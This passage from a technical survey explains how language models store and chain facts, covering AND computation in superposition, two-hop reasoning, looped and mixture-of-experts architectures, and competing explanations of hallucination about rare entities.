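Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights represents all the ANDs. A linear probe (a linear classifier trained on a network's internal vectors) could therefore find features the network never uses. They advise caution in treating a successful probe as evidence of what a model computes.

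### The same counting bound

A layer with far fewer neurons than ANDs is consistent with the lower bound in the table because "all pairs" is one fixed function. The function doesn't have to be specified, so the counting bound requires no bits. The readout contains the information about which pair belongs to which output. It has one number per neuron for every pair, and the neuron count doesn't include these numbers. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trains a toy model on this problem, treats the readout as a trainable stand-in for later layers that use many of the ANDs.

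Adler and Shavit include that information. In their version of the task, the network must output the ANDs of an arbitrary list of J pairs, in the list's order. The outputs are also in superposition, so the next layer can use them in the same way.

With 1,000 features, each entry on the list is one of 499,500 pairs, which takes about 19 bits to specify. A list of 10,000 ANDs therefore takes about 189,000 bits, almost exactly as many as 10,000 facts with 499,500 possible answers each. The output's position on the list is the key, and the pair of inputs is the value. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the list takes only about 71,000 bits.

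The proof applies to any architecture and any activation function, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that get some inputs wrong. With a constant number of bits per parameter, computing J ANDs takes at least on the order of J log J parameters. A layer with m × m matrices can therefore compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. The limit for one-to-one facts has the same form. One of the paper's tasks, permuting a set of features, amounts to a one-to-one fact table, since every input has to switch on its own output.

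They also construct networks that come close to the limit, with about √J log J neurons and J log² J parameters. The basic design assigns each AND a random set of neurons and connects both inputs to all of them. A neuron in the set becomes active when both inputs are on. The sets overlap, so some neurons also respond to other ANDs, but averaging over the whole set and applying a threshold removes these false signals.

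The design fails for an input that takes part in many ANDs, because its sets cover too many neurons. For inputs in more than J^(1/4) ANDs (10 if J is 10,000), Adler and Shavit switch to designs closer to that of Hänni and colleagues, where each input has one random set of neurons for all its ANDs.

All of this assumes that at most two inputs are on at once. For v active inputs, the required width grows by a factor of about v·2^v log K. At v = 10, v·2^v alone is 10,240, so the construction offers little guidance for a model with dozens of active features. The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their separate sets of neurons in small networks after ordinary training, but the toy model in *Compressed Computation* learned a dense circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output.

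### Reuse and accumulated error

Although a fact and an AND take a similar number of bits, an AND applies to many more inputs. A stored fact answers queries with one key, but the AND of two features gives the right result whatever other features are on. With 1,000 features, there are about 41 billion ways to have exactly four on, and the list of 10,000 ANDs determines the correct output for all of them. A lookup table would need a separate entry for each. The ANDs can replace the table only because the outputs follow a rule, and they couldn't produce an arbitrary answer for every input.

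Computation also needs less noisy outputs than top-1 retrieval does, because another layer has to use the result. Hänni and colleagues prove that even when two features are each linearly separable (a plane divides the cases where the feature is on from those where it is off), there may be no following MLP layer that can make their AND linearly separable. They therefore require each readout to lie within ε of 0 or 1.

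Errors can grow from layer to layer. If every layer doubled the error, 1% would become 64% after six layers. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by inserting an error-correction layer after each computing layer, which outputs the same features with less interference. The correction works for up to about m^1.5 features in a network of width m. A deep network therefore needs a width of about K^(2/3) to handle K features, compared with √K for a single layer. For one million features, the deep network needs a width of 10,000 and the single layer 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of active features. The deep network also needs twice as many layers as the circuit it imitates.

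Adler and Shavit avoid the extra width by using thresholds that set small values to exactly 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1, so no error reaches the next computing step.

It isn't clear how much language models rely on error correction. Researchers found that small changes to an internal vector in GPT-2 often barely affect the output, as one would expect if later layers remove noise. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence of error correction.

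### Two-hop questions

Chained facts bring reuse and depth together. Suppose a dataset has S people and R relations, such as mother and boss, and each relation links every person to another person at random. "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" then requires two lookups, or hops. A network could answer such questions by:

- storing all SR² answers separately, which takes SR² log2 S bits;
- storing each person's relations once and using this lookup for both hops, which takes SR log2 S bits;
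- storing the lookup twice, with the second copy in later layers, which takes 2SR log2 S bits.

For 1,000 people and 17 relations, the three methods compare as follows. The parameter counts assume the usual rate of 2 bits per parameter.

| Method | Bits | Parameters | Can it answer a new combination of hops? | Can it chain a fact seen only in one-hop questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | 2.9 million | 1.4 million | no | no |
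| One reusable lookup | 170,000 | 85,000 | yes | yes |
| Two copies of the lookup | 340,000 | 170,000 | yes | no |

The reusable lookup is the most compact, but an ordinary transformer can't easily run it. Each layer processes a token once, in a fixed order. If a set of layers has to finish before Bob's mother is available, the same layers can't run again to find her boss. A second copy of the facts in later layers solves this, but training adds a fact to that copy only if the fact appears as the second hop of a question, so facts that appear only in one-hop questions are missing from it.

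Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested which method transformers learn in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 random relations to other people and four other attributes, such as a birth city. The training data included every fact as a one-hop question, and ten two-hop questions for each one-hop question. The models had 250,000 to 15 million parameters, and most had four layers. They typically trained for about 10 million steps.

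Models trained only on one-hop questions stored about 1.6 bits per parameter. Earlier runs with four relations and different training settings had come closer to 2. For two-hop questions, the researchers used each model's loss to calculate how many bits it would have stored under each of the three methods, then checked which method gave a rate near 2 bits per parameter. The two-copy method fit far better than the others.

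This alone isn't conclusive because, as Johnston and colleagues point out, they are testing both the method and the 2-bit rate at once. The rate for one copy would be only about half as high, so an uncertainty between 1.6 and 2 bits is too small to confuse one copy with two. But when the researchers counted two copies, the two-hop models came close to 2 bits, a higher rate than that of the one-hop models. Taken literally, this suggests that the two-hop models stored somewhat less than two complete copies, though the approximate conversion from loss to bits could also explain the discrepancy.

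The tests on new questions are stronger evidence. When Johnston and colleagues removed only particular complete two-hop questions from the training data, the models could still answer them, which a table of all answers can't do. But when they removed every two-hop question with a particular first or second hop, the models failed on that hop, even though they had seen the fact as a one-hop question. We would expect this if the models store two separate copies of the facts. For example, a model could learn who Bob's mother is and still be unable to use this fact in a two-hop question.

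The training mix can also lead a small model towards the table of all answers. When training includes ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, each two-hop question appears about 0.6 times as often as each one-hop question if there are 17 relations, but 2.5 times as often if there are four, because there are fewer combinations. With four relations, some small models memorized two-hop answers one by one, learned hardly any one-hop facts and couldn't answer new questions. Johnston and colleagues suggest that these models had filled their capacity with separate answers, and would have had to get worse at questions they already answered correctly before they could learn the one-hop facts.

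### A probe that found nothing

If a model looks up Bob's mother first, her identity should be present somewhere in its internal vectors. Johnston and colleagues trained linear probes to find it at various token positions. The probes recovered this intermediate person no better in models that could answer new questions than in models that had memorized separate answers. They also recovered her hardly any better than they recovered an arbitrary relation of Bob's.

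Other researchers had found intermediate answers in transformers that learned to chain facts, so it is surprising that the linear probes didn't find them here. This doesn't prove that the intermediate answers were absent, since a linear probe can miss information stored in a nonlinear form. A probe can also find features that a network doesn't use, as Hänni and colleagues showed with random layers. In this case, the number of stored bits and the errors on new questions distinguished the two kinds of model, but the probe results did not.

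### Writing down the intermediate answer

A model can also write out the name of Bob's mother before it answers, which is called chain of thought. When Johnston and colleagues trained models this way, the models learned more facts than they could have if each fact had to be stored twice. Their capacity approached what it would be if each fact were stored once and reused. Because the written name is part of the text, it passes through the first layers like any other token, and the model can use the facts stored there again.

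The models generalized less regularly than this account predicts. They always generalized to new second hops, but never to people who hadn't appeared as the first person in a training question. Results for other kinds of held-out questions varied between training runs. The models sometimes had to output a word in a position where it had never occurred during training, and the researchers suspect that this interfered.

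A dataset can also include facts that follow from chaining other facts in it. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer models on three relations in which the third always combined the other two, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". A third of these facts can be derived from the rest. With 360 or more facts, the models needed less width than they did for the same number of random facts. This difference disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size. They measured only the required width, so the result doesn't show how a single layer uses the pattern.

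### How storage grows with the number of hops

Ravfogel and colleagues analysed chains of k hops. In their transformer for single facts, each subject's row in the embedding table contained the answers to all its relations. This isn't enough for a chain, because a question about the boss of Bob's mother gives the network access to Bob's row, but the answer is in his mother's row.

They calculated how much information the attention and MLP layers must contain to make up for this. Let W be the number of bits in those layers and D the number of bits in one token's embedding. A transformer that answers every k-hop question correctly in a single pass needs

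W ≥ (R − 1)S log2(S/e) − SD − RD

This inequality comes from counting all possible sets of facts and subtracting what the embeddings can hold. The transformer must also satisfy

W ≥ p[R^k (log2 S − 1) − D] − RD, with p = S/(2R^(2k)), rounded down

Each person is the start of R^k possible chains of k relations. The proof picks p people whose chains never meet. Each person's embedding has room for D bits about the ends of these chains, and W has to store the rest.

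The bound is weak. For 1,000 people, 17 relations and two hops, p is zero, so the inequality for separate chains is uninformative. For one million people and four relations, p is 1,953. If each embedding has the 80 bits needed for that person's own relations, W must have at least about 435,000 bits, whereas a second copy of the lookup would take 80 million. Ravfogel and colleagues leave a tighter bound for embeddings of intermediate size to future work.

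Counting the possible datasets can't prove that a transformer must store its facts twice, because the second copy contains no new information. The case for two copies therefore depends on the experiments and on the fixed order of the layers.

Ravfogel and colleagues also describe transformers that do answer k-hop questions. Up to constant factors, they need:

| Design | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
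|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup in every layer | k | k + log S + log R | SR |
| All chains in the embeddings | k | R^k log S + k | R^k log S |
| Chain of thought | 1 | R log S + k | R log S |

These designs correspond to the three methods for two-hop questions. In the design with a lookup in every layer, each layer has a complete copy of the facts and carries out one hop. The design with all chains in the embeddings stores a table of all answers, with each subject's answers in that subject's row. At each layer, a relation from the question rules out the branches that don't match it. The table grows quickly with the number of hops. With 17 relations, each person has 289 two-hop answers and 4,913 three-hop answers.

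With chain of thought, one layer and one copy of the facts are enough for any number of hops. When the model writes the name of Bob's mother, the next step starts by reading her embedding, which stores who her boss is. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the output step as a memory fetch. This takes more time, since the model has to generate a token for every hop.

### Architectures that reuse layers

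A looped model runs the same stack of layers several times before it produces a token. This returns an intermediate result to the first layer as a vector, whereas chain of thought returns it as a word. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run their layers four times.

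They first tested whether looping increases storage. Models with 1 to 40 million parameters learned invented biographies of up to 500,000 people, seeing each one 1,000 times. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they looped four times or made a single pass. This agrees with the counting bound, since using a weight four times doesn't give it more possible values.

Looping did help with a task that requires little storage but many steps. The models had to evaluate nested sums and products, with all results reduced to remainders after division by 23, and give the answer without intermediate steps. A complete table for one of these operations has only 529 entries. The table below shows accuracy on the longest expressions in each test:

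| Layers × passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 × 1 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 × 1 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

The looped model always did better than an unlooped model with the same number of parameters. Running three layers four times takes about as much computation as running twelve layers once, but the three-layer model did much better on the longest expressions while storing a quarter as many layers. Extra passes therefore can't be the only reason for the improvement. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights makes a repeating procedure easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to learn it separately at each depth.

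Looped models also learned to answer three-hop questions about invented people from fewer examples than an unlooped model with the same number of parameters. If transformers need a copy of the facts for each hop, a looped model should need only one. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this prediction directly, because they measured how many training questions the models needed, not how many facts a model of a given size could chain.

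Zhu and colleagues also prove that a one-layer looped transformer can decide whether a chain of links connects two items, using a number of passes that grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. The transformer works on all pairs of items in parallel and joins short paths into longer ones. Its width must be twice the number of items, and it uses a simpler form of attention than Ouro does. They say that the theorem doesn't by itself explain the experimental results.

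The larger models show a similar difference between storing facts and using them. Extra passes improved Ouro's scores much more in categories that depend on reasoning than in those that depend mainly on knowledge. But adding passes beyond the number used in training didn't help. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 41.2% with one pass to 67.5% with four, then fell to 64.5% with eight.

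### Architectures that add storage

Mixture-of-experts models shift the balance toward storing facts. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but not the number of layers each token passes through. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) reports that adding experts improves memorization more than reasoning. This fits the biography experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which mixture-of-experts models stored facts in nearly all their parameters.

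Extra storage may still help with reasoning indirectly. Cheng and colleagues suggest this for Engram, whose lookup tables seem to free layers for other work.

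## Does interference between stored facts make models confabulate about rare entities?

A weight matrix always returns a vector, even for a name it stores no facts about, whereas a database would return nothing. Some candidate answer always scores highest, so a model that never learned a minor athlete's birthplace can still name a city. Researchers call such plausible but false answers hallucinations or confabulations. According to the interference hypothesis, crosstalk from other stored facts leads the model to the wrong answer and makes that answer look as certain as a right one.

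### What crosstalk predicts

When an outer-product memory with d = 1,000 is queried with a key it never stored, every score comes entirely from crosstalk. With 10,000 stored facts, the highest of these scores is typically about 0.39, while the correct answer to a stored key scores about 1, so rejecting scores below 0.7 would catch nearly every unknown key. With 46,500 facts, the highest crosstalk score is about 0.9 and correct scores vary by about 0.22 around 1, so no cutoff separates known from unknown keys well.

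A high score still doesn't make an answer look certain, because other candidates may score almost as high. If one multiplies the scores by 20 and applies softmax, the memory with 10,000 facts typically gives:

| Query | Probability of the top answer |
|---|---|
| A stored key | over 99.9% |
| An unknown key, unlike any stored key | 3% |
| An unknown key that overlaps a stored key by 0.5 | 23% |
| An unknown key that overlaps a stored key by 0.8 | 99% |

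In this memory, ordinary crosstalk produces an uncertain guess. A confident wrong answer requires a stored key that closely resembles the query.

When a fact is stored weakly, another fact can override it even if their keys are not very similar. Under Cabannes and colleagues' approximation, a fact seen 100 times has about seven times the weight of a fact seen once. A query about the rare fact then returns the frequent fact's answer if their keys overlap by more than about 1/7.

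If crosstalk causes confabulation, errors should increase as a model of fixed size learns more facts, and decrease when a larger model learns the same facts. But any memory that runs short of space would show both trends, however it stores facts. Crosstalk more specifically predicts that a wrong answer will be the correct answer for a similar key. Even this is informative only if the facts are random, because a model could otherwise make a sensible guess without any interference, such as Tokyo for the birthplace of a person called Hiroshi Tanaka.

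### Errors on facts the model has seen

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate two reasons for a wrong answer. The model may never have seen the fact, or it may have stored the fact too imprecisely. Suppose there are Q possible questions with M equally likely answers each, and the model has seen N of the facts and has B bits for their answers. Its error rate over all the questions is then at least

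(N/Q) δ(B/N) + (1 − N/Q)(1 − 1/M)

The second term comes from guessing on unseen facts. In the first, δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate on seen facts with r bits for each. Below log2 M bits per fact, it is the solution of

log2 M − h(δ) − δ log2(M − 1) = r, with h(δ) = −δ log2 δ − (1 − δ) log2(1 − δ)

A fact with ten possible answers takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can store 48 facts perfectly. If the model has seen 500 facts, storing 48 and guessing the rest gives 81% errors. Spreading the 160 bits across all 500 facts with the best possible code gives 65% errors. Storing every fact unreliably therefore gets the most answers right when memory is small. Under cross-entropy loss, neither strategy is better when facts are equally frequent, because each bit of storage can lower the total loss by at most one bit, whichever fact it goes to.

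Wang and colleagues then used LoRA adapters to teach Qwen3-8B random digits for invented names. Each fact appeared 20 times in training, however many facts there were. The table shows the error rate on these facts, for which guessing would give 90%:

| Facts | Adapter rank 4 | Adapter rank 16 | Adapter rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
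| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Rarity can't explain this increase, because every fact had the same number of exposures. A lack of storage capacity can't explain it either. The 28,672 digits contain about 95,000 bits, and the rank-4 adapter has about 3.1 million trainable parameters. At the 0.53 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured for attention adapters on a smaller Qwen model, the rank-4 adapter could hold about 1.6 million bits.

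Interference during training is a more likely cause. With 512 facts, each fact recurs about every four updates, but with 28,672 it recurs about every 224 updates, and the updates in between may undo part of what the model learned. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it can't be inferred from the errors either, because each wrong digit is the correct answer for thousands of other names.

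Rewording the questions made the errors more frequent. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the error rate rose from 3.5% to 15.2% with 512 facts and from 33.4% to 57.1% with 8,192 facts. We would expect this if new wording shifts the key and storing more facts leaves smaller margins.

Wang and colleagues also tested facts that follow from one another. When each group of ten questions depended on one underlying fact, the error rate for 28,672 questions fell from 87% to 56%. They conclude that the load depends on the number of independent facts. But that number is only part of the explanation, because these questions depended on 2,868 underlying facts, and 2,048 unrelated facts produced only 8% errors.

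### Why a small memory can accept false claims

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, compare a model that has to judge whether a claim is true to a Bloom filter, a compact way of recording which items belong to a set. The filter is a row of bits that all start switched off. Several hash functions map each item to positions in the row, and storing the item switches on the bits at those positions. The filter accepts a query if all the bits at the query's positions are on.

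Like Willshaw's net, a Bloom filter never rejects a stored item, but it accepts a new item if stored items have switched on all the bits for that item. With ten bits per stored item and seven hash functions, this happens for about 0.8% of new items.

Guo and Li extend the analysis to models that give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. The model has seen every true claim, everything else is false, and true claims are a tiny share of the plausible ones. They prove that the number of bits needed per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of true and false claims, which measures how different the two distributions are. Under the logarithmic loss that language models use, the best strategy gives all true claims the same score. It gives that score to a fraction q of the false claims as well, and zero to the rest. This takes

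log2(1/q) bits per fact.

With 5 bits per fact, 1 in 32 false claims gets the same score as the true ones. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so about 11 of them would score the same as the right one. Reducing this to one wrong birthday takes about 8.5 bits per fact, which is also the counting bound for storing a birthday.

The shared score depends on the mix of claims in training. If true and false claims appear equally often, 32 out of 33 claims with this score are true, and the loss is lowest at a confidence of 97%. If all 365 dates for each person appear equally often instead, only about one in 12 claims with this score is true, and the best confidence is about 8%. The theorem explains why some false claims are indistinguishable from facts, but high confidence in them also requires a training mix weighted towards true claims.

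No cutoff applied afterwards can separate claims with equal scores. Training the model to give up some facts would help, however. Xu and colleagues prove that a memory with R bits per fact that recognises a fraction α of the facts must accept at least a fraction

2^(−(R + h(α))/α)

of the false claims, where h is the same function as above. At 5 bits per fact, recognising every fact means accepting at least 1 in 32 false claims. Recognising only half the facts lowers this minimum to 1 in 4,096.

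In Guo and Li's experiments, small transformers learned to distinguish 15,145 random letter strings from all others. Most other strings scored near zero, but some scored as high as the stored ones. The models stored close to 2 bits per parameter. Measured as information, the difference between the score distributions for stored strings and other strings was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the same losses.

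LoRA adapters trained on 10,000 random identifiers or real book numbers came within 14–22% of the minimum. They stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, about a tenth of what most of Tan and colleagues' adapters stored on random strings, so they probably weren't full either. Guo and Li point out that their bound depends on how much information a model actually stores about the facts, which can be far less than its parameters could hold.

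Xu and colleagues add rules that compete with facts for this information. Their models learned facts about invented entities, together with rules for combining them, such as "a father's mother is a grandmother". With the number of training facts fixed, adding rules led to more false claims scoring at least as high as the lowest-scoring true fact. Larger models reduced the problem. The measure is strict, because a single badly learned fact can raise the count.

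These results support the idea that limited memory causes hallucination, but they don't identify crosstalk as the mechanism. Crosstalk would concentrate false acceptances on claims that resemble stored facts, whereas an ideal memory could scatter them at random, as a hash function does. Guo and Li's comparison of score distributions can't distinguish these two patterns.

### Errors that need no memory limit

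Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that a model would make some errors even with unlimited memory. They consider arbitrary facts and a calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur in real text. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated that the share of facts in future text that are missing from the training data is about the fraction of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once.

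A calibrated model has to give this much probability to facts it hasn't seen. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without a further assumption about the unseen claims' probabilities, one version of the bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of those claims.

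*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of birthday examples concern people who appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem subtracts error terms from this figure, so for a perfectly calibrated model it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with one million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

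This argument doesn't cover facts that occur many times. For example, Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent research paper titles, because most papers appear in several places. They mention limited capacity as a possible cause of such errors. Errors on repeated facts are therefore better evidence for a memory problem than errors on facts that appeared once.

Evaluation can encourage guessing too. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise a model's score. They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. They develop the argument further in a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes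 hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

Grading helps explain why a model answers at all, but not which wrong answer it gives. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. That looks more like guessing among many dates than retrieving the same similar person's birthday each time.

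A model can also give wrong answers because it hasn't finished learning. Nichani and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer whose embeddings are exactly perpendicular, so different tokens cause no crosstalk. They proved that if there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns which answers go with each relation and ignores the subject. At this stage, if asked for the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country. This happens because each relation appears with many subjects, so the model trains on more examples containing "capital" than "France".

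In an experiment with 4 relations and 8 possible answers to each, the loss started near log 32, the value for guessing among all 32 answers. It then stayed for a while near log 8, the value for guessing among the 8 answers that fit the relation, before falling to zero. A transformer with ordinary softmax attention and random embeddings went through a similar stage. A model might still guess this way about rare names after it has learned the common ones, but the theorem covers only equally frequent facts.

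Finally, a model may confabulate because it fails to detect that it lacks a fact. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found directions in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 models that are active for names the model can recall facts about, and others that are active for names it can't. Strengthening the "known" direction made the chat model answer questions about unknown entities instead of refusing.

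Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declines such questions by default, but features that respond to familiar names suppress the refusal. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall his papers. Crosstalk might contribute to such mistakes, because an unknown name that resembles a known one could activate the same features. The experiments show why the model answers instead of declining, but they don't show where the wrong answer comes from.

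### Tracing wrong answers to other facts

Models answer questions about popular subjects better than questions about obscure ones, as the Wikipedia tests by Gu and colleagues show. Nearly all of these accounts predict this, so it can't decide between them. They differ more in which facts should fail and what the wrong answers should be:

| Explanation | Can facts seen many times fail? | Which wrong answers should appear? |
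|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk | yes, in a crowded memory | answers of similar keys |
| Ideal memory with too few bits | yes | no particular pattern |
| Facts seen once or never | no | any plausible answer |
| Relation-only stage | yes, early in training | common answers for the relation |
| Faulty "known entity" signal | yes | not specified |

The clearest evidence of interference comes from Ravfogel and colleagues' undersized transformers. When these models made errors, they mostly gave the same subject's answer to a different relation. They had seen every fact in training, and the facts were random, so one answer gave no clue to another. With 16 relations and 4,096 possible answers, fewer than 1% of random errors would fit this pattern. The wrong answers therefore came largely from facts with overlapping keys. But the subjects weren't rare, so this result shows that interference occurs under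 load without showing that it explains errors about rare entities.

Fact editing provides causal evidence that changing one fact can damage others. But the edits change the weights artificially, so they don't show how often ordinary training causes the same damage.

In 2025, Yuji Zhang and colleagues tested competition between common and rare facts, which they call knowledge overshadowing. They trained models on statements that shared most of their wording but had different answers, and included some statements more often than others. When asked about a rarer statement, the models often gave the more frequent statement's answer. The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. It also rose with the logarithm of the ratio between the length of the shared wording and the length of the part that differed.

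Crosstalk predicts both trends, because the frequent fact has a larger weight and more shared wording makes the keys more similar. But the error rate also rose with the logarithm of model size, and if a shortage of space caused the errors, larger models should make fewer. A model that ignored the distinguishing words would also give the same wrong answers, much as in the relation-only stage. The experiment shows that common facts can displace similar rare ones, but not that a crowded memory is the reason.
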